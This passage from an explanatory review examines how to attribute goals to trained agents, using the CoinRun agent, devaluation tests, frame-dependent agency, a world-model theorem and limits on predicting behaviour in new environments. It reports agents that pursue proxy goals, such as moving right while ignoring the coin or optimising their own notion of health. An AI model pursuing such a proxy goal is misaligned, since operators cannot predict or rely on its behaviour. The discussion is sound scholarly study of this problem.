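To test the link between action and outcome, the experimenter can change what an action does and leave the outcome alone. The wall in column 7 of the grid changes what pressing right does, and the rightward heuristic fails the test. A network without memory can respond only if the change is visible, so testing whether an agent notices that a button has stopped working requires an agent with memory.

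A devaluation test must devalue the outcome named in the goal attribution. Some earlier results resemble failed devaluation tests. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected keys that it could never use, and Arghal and colleagues' language model sometimes fetched a key when there was no door. But these tests removed only a key's usefulness for something else, so keys would be just as valuable as before to an agent that values them for their own sake.

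Passing the test doesn't establish planning, because a rule such as "turn away if lava is in view" would be enough to pass. To make this less likely, the news should come in a form that never accompanied the outcome in training. Failing it doesn't rule out planning either. Dickinson's heavily trained rats lost the tendency to act on goals at that lever but kept the general ability to do so.

Abel and Ho describe another testable property, the ability to combine goals learned separately. In their example, a rat has learned one route to collect a large cheese and a small blue one, and another to collect the same large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averaged the two behaviours, it might go straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals first and then worked out a route, it would collect all three. An experimenter could run the same test on a network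 that accepts goals as input, using pairs of goals that never occurred together in training.

### Attributions that depend on the observer

All these approaches assume that an observer can name the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this assumption fails, and that goal-directedness therefore can't be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Adding a detail to a goal always gives another goal, and the observed behaviour often fits both.

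They also object to the usual formal models. If a maze contains no cheese, every walk through it is equally good under these models, so wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue cheese. If a second mouse is present and moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The first mouse can't tell which without modelling the second, which may be modelling the first. Doing these calculations exactly soon becomes infeasible.

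They argue that looking inside the network doesn't help, because different internal states can implement the same goal. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This result has little bearing on the studies of planning networks, in which researchers read activations in one network at a time. Two networks can learn the same task with differently arranged weights, so it is harder to build a probe that works across many networks than one that reads a plan from a single network.

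The argument about detail is more convincing, but it is a stronger objection to naming one final goal than to comparing two candidates. An operator seldom needs to know a mouse's final goal, but she may need to know whether it will leave the cheese if she removes the smell, and an experiment can answer that. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to such uses, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations, though they acknowledge that the simulations may go out of date as people use agents in new ways.

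Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a related argument about agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They hold that nobody can decide whether a system has agency without first making four choices, which together form a reference frame. Each choice has a counterpart for the CoinRun agent:

| Choice in the frame | Example for the CoinRun agent |
|---|---|
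| Where the system ends and its surroundings begin | Whether to include the critic, or the random number generator that picks each move |
| Which variables count when tracing the source of an action | Whether the model of the situation includes the training process or only the finished network |
| What counts as a meaningful goal | Whether "press right" qualifies, or only a destination |
| What counts as adapting | Whether different moves for different images are enough, or the policy itself has to change |

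In this case, the actor and the critic point to different goals. An observer who draws the boundary around both therefore has no single goal to attribute, but an observer who draws it around only the actor may have one.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once drivers and police agree to measure it relative to the road, whether someone was speeding is a matter of fact. A purpose can fix the frame for a goal in the same way. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent should draw the boundary around whatever will run after deployment and leave out the critic. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness could become a principle for choosing frames. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to future work.

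### What success at many goals reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its policy must encode a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible policy would achieve. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, an observer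 can then recover an estimate from the policy whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The observer tells the agent to press the button 100 times and aim for the door to open either at most 60 times or more than 60 times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. The observer then repeats the test with other thresholds. If the agent's choice switches when the threshold reaches 70, the probability is about 0.7.

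For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Maximum number of sub-goals, *n* | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if it can handle long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error limit at *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition.

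Richens and colleagues trained agents in a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's condition. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next state. An optimal agent of this kind presses the button most likely to achieve the goal immediately. Its choice shows which button is better but not how likely either is to work, because it would choose the same button whether the chances were 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow down the transition probabilities from such a policy, so good one-step choices don't require a world model.

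A policy can contain a world model without planning with it. The theorem concerns the information in the policy, and Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't establish how the agent uses that information. An enormous lookup table of the best moves for every goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions. An observer could recover the world model by querying the table, but the observer's procedure would do all the calculation. The mechanistic claim holds only if the network itself plans with its model.

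The theorem also doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, which receives no goal as input, so an observer can't give it goals to choose between. Language model agents come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions because they accept goals in their prompts, but they usually can't observe the full state of their environment.

### What behaviour reveals about a new environment

Even a correct world model of the training environment does not determine what the agent will do when someone changes that environment. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together after a button press. The lamp may trigger the buzzer, or the buzzer may trigger the lamp. Both arrangements give the same probabilities unless someone disconnects the lamp. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

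In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer in this situation. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal causal model, and that model correctly predicts the effect of every action in training. The observer sees how well each action worked there but can't see the model. The agent then enters an environment where someone has fixed a variable. Bellot and colleagues ask whether the observer can rule out any action there.

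In their medical example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and a second drug will hold every patient's blood pressure at one level. In the training data, 40% of patients had that level. With treatment 1, all of them recovered, and with treatment 0, half of them did. Treatment 1 looks better, but the data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level, because hidden factors may influence both their blood pressure and their recovery. The agent could believe any recovery rate in these ranges:

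| Treatment | Lowest rate consistent with the data | Highest rate consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 20% | 80% |

The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure and recovered in the same proportions, treatment 1 would achieve at least 90% and treatment 0 at most 55%. The observer could then be certain that the agent won't choose treatment 0. In general, when the agent has no further information about the case, the observer can rule out treatment 0 in favour of treatment 1 exactly when

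*P*₁(*z*, recovery) > *P*₀(*z*, recovery) + 1 − *P*₀(*z*)

where *z* is the fixed value of the variable, and *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the training probabilities under each treatment. The more common *z* was in training, the easier this condition is to meet. If *z* almost never occurred, the left side is near 0 and the right side is near 1, so training behaviour rules out nothing.

Someone may have watched an agent only on levels with the coin at the right end and want to know what it will do when the coin is elsewhere. Knowing that the agent has an accurate model of its training levels and maximises expected utility wouldn't be enough to tell them.

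Bellot and colleagues show that the limits become tighter if the agent's model is also accurate in other environments, or if the observer knows something about which hidden factors are at work. If the agent learns that some variable will behave differently but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the agent did in training.

So far, the observer has known what the agent is maximising. In a variant of the example, the agent pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured recovery at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers. In the original example, the data guaranteed that the agent's estimate for treatment 1 was at most 0.4 below its estimate for treatment 0. In the variant, that limit rises to 0.64. With no assumption about how the two notions of health relate, it rises to 1, the largest possible gap.

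These results concern inference from behaviour alone. Someone who has reconstructed a policy's mechanism can predict its behaviour much better, even if the policy has no goal. For example, anyone who knows the rightward heuristic can predict what the agent will do on every layout of the grid. Testing the agent in the new environment also removes the problem for the conditions tested.

### Rewording the claim about CoinRun

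"The CoinRun agent wants to reach the right end" leaves its subject, its range and its mechanism unstated. A careful version first specifies that it concerns one trained actor with frozen weights, without its critic. It then makes one of these claims:

| Claim | Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "On the levels tested, the actor usually ran past the coin and kept moving right, as a planner aiming for the farthest point would." | Recorded runs, with an invisible coin as the baseline |
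| Predictive | "On new kinds of level, the actor will get as far right as the layout allows, even if the route first leads left." | Better predictions than a fitted heuristic on levels with detours and dead ends, with both models fixed beforehand |
| Mechanistic | "The network represents possible routes, compares how far right they lead, and acts on the result." | Routes decoded from activations, signs that the network compares them, and edits to them that redirect the agent |

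So far, only the descriptive claim has the evidence it requires, from Langosco and colleagues' experiments.

Whether "wants" is the right word depends on which account of goals one accepts. On Dennett's account, the predictive claim would justify the word within the range of levels tested. Block's argument is a reason to wait for evidence about the mechanism. Dickinson's criterion requires another experiment, such as covering the right end with visible lava to see whether the agent still sets off towards it.

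Until someone runs these tests, an operator can write: "This agent moves right, avoids some hazards and mostly ignores the coin. Nobody has tested whether it will take a detour to get further right." From this description, she knows not to rely on the coin to attract the agent or assume that a wall will stop it.
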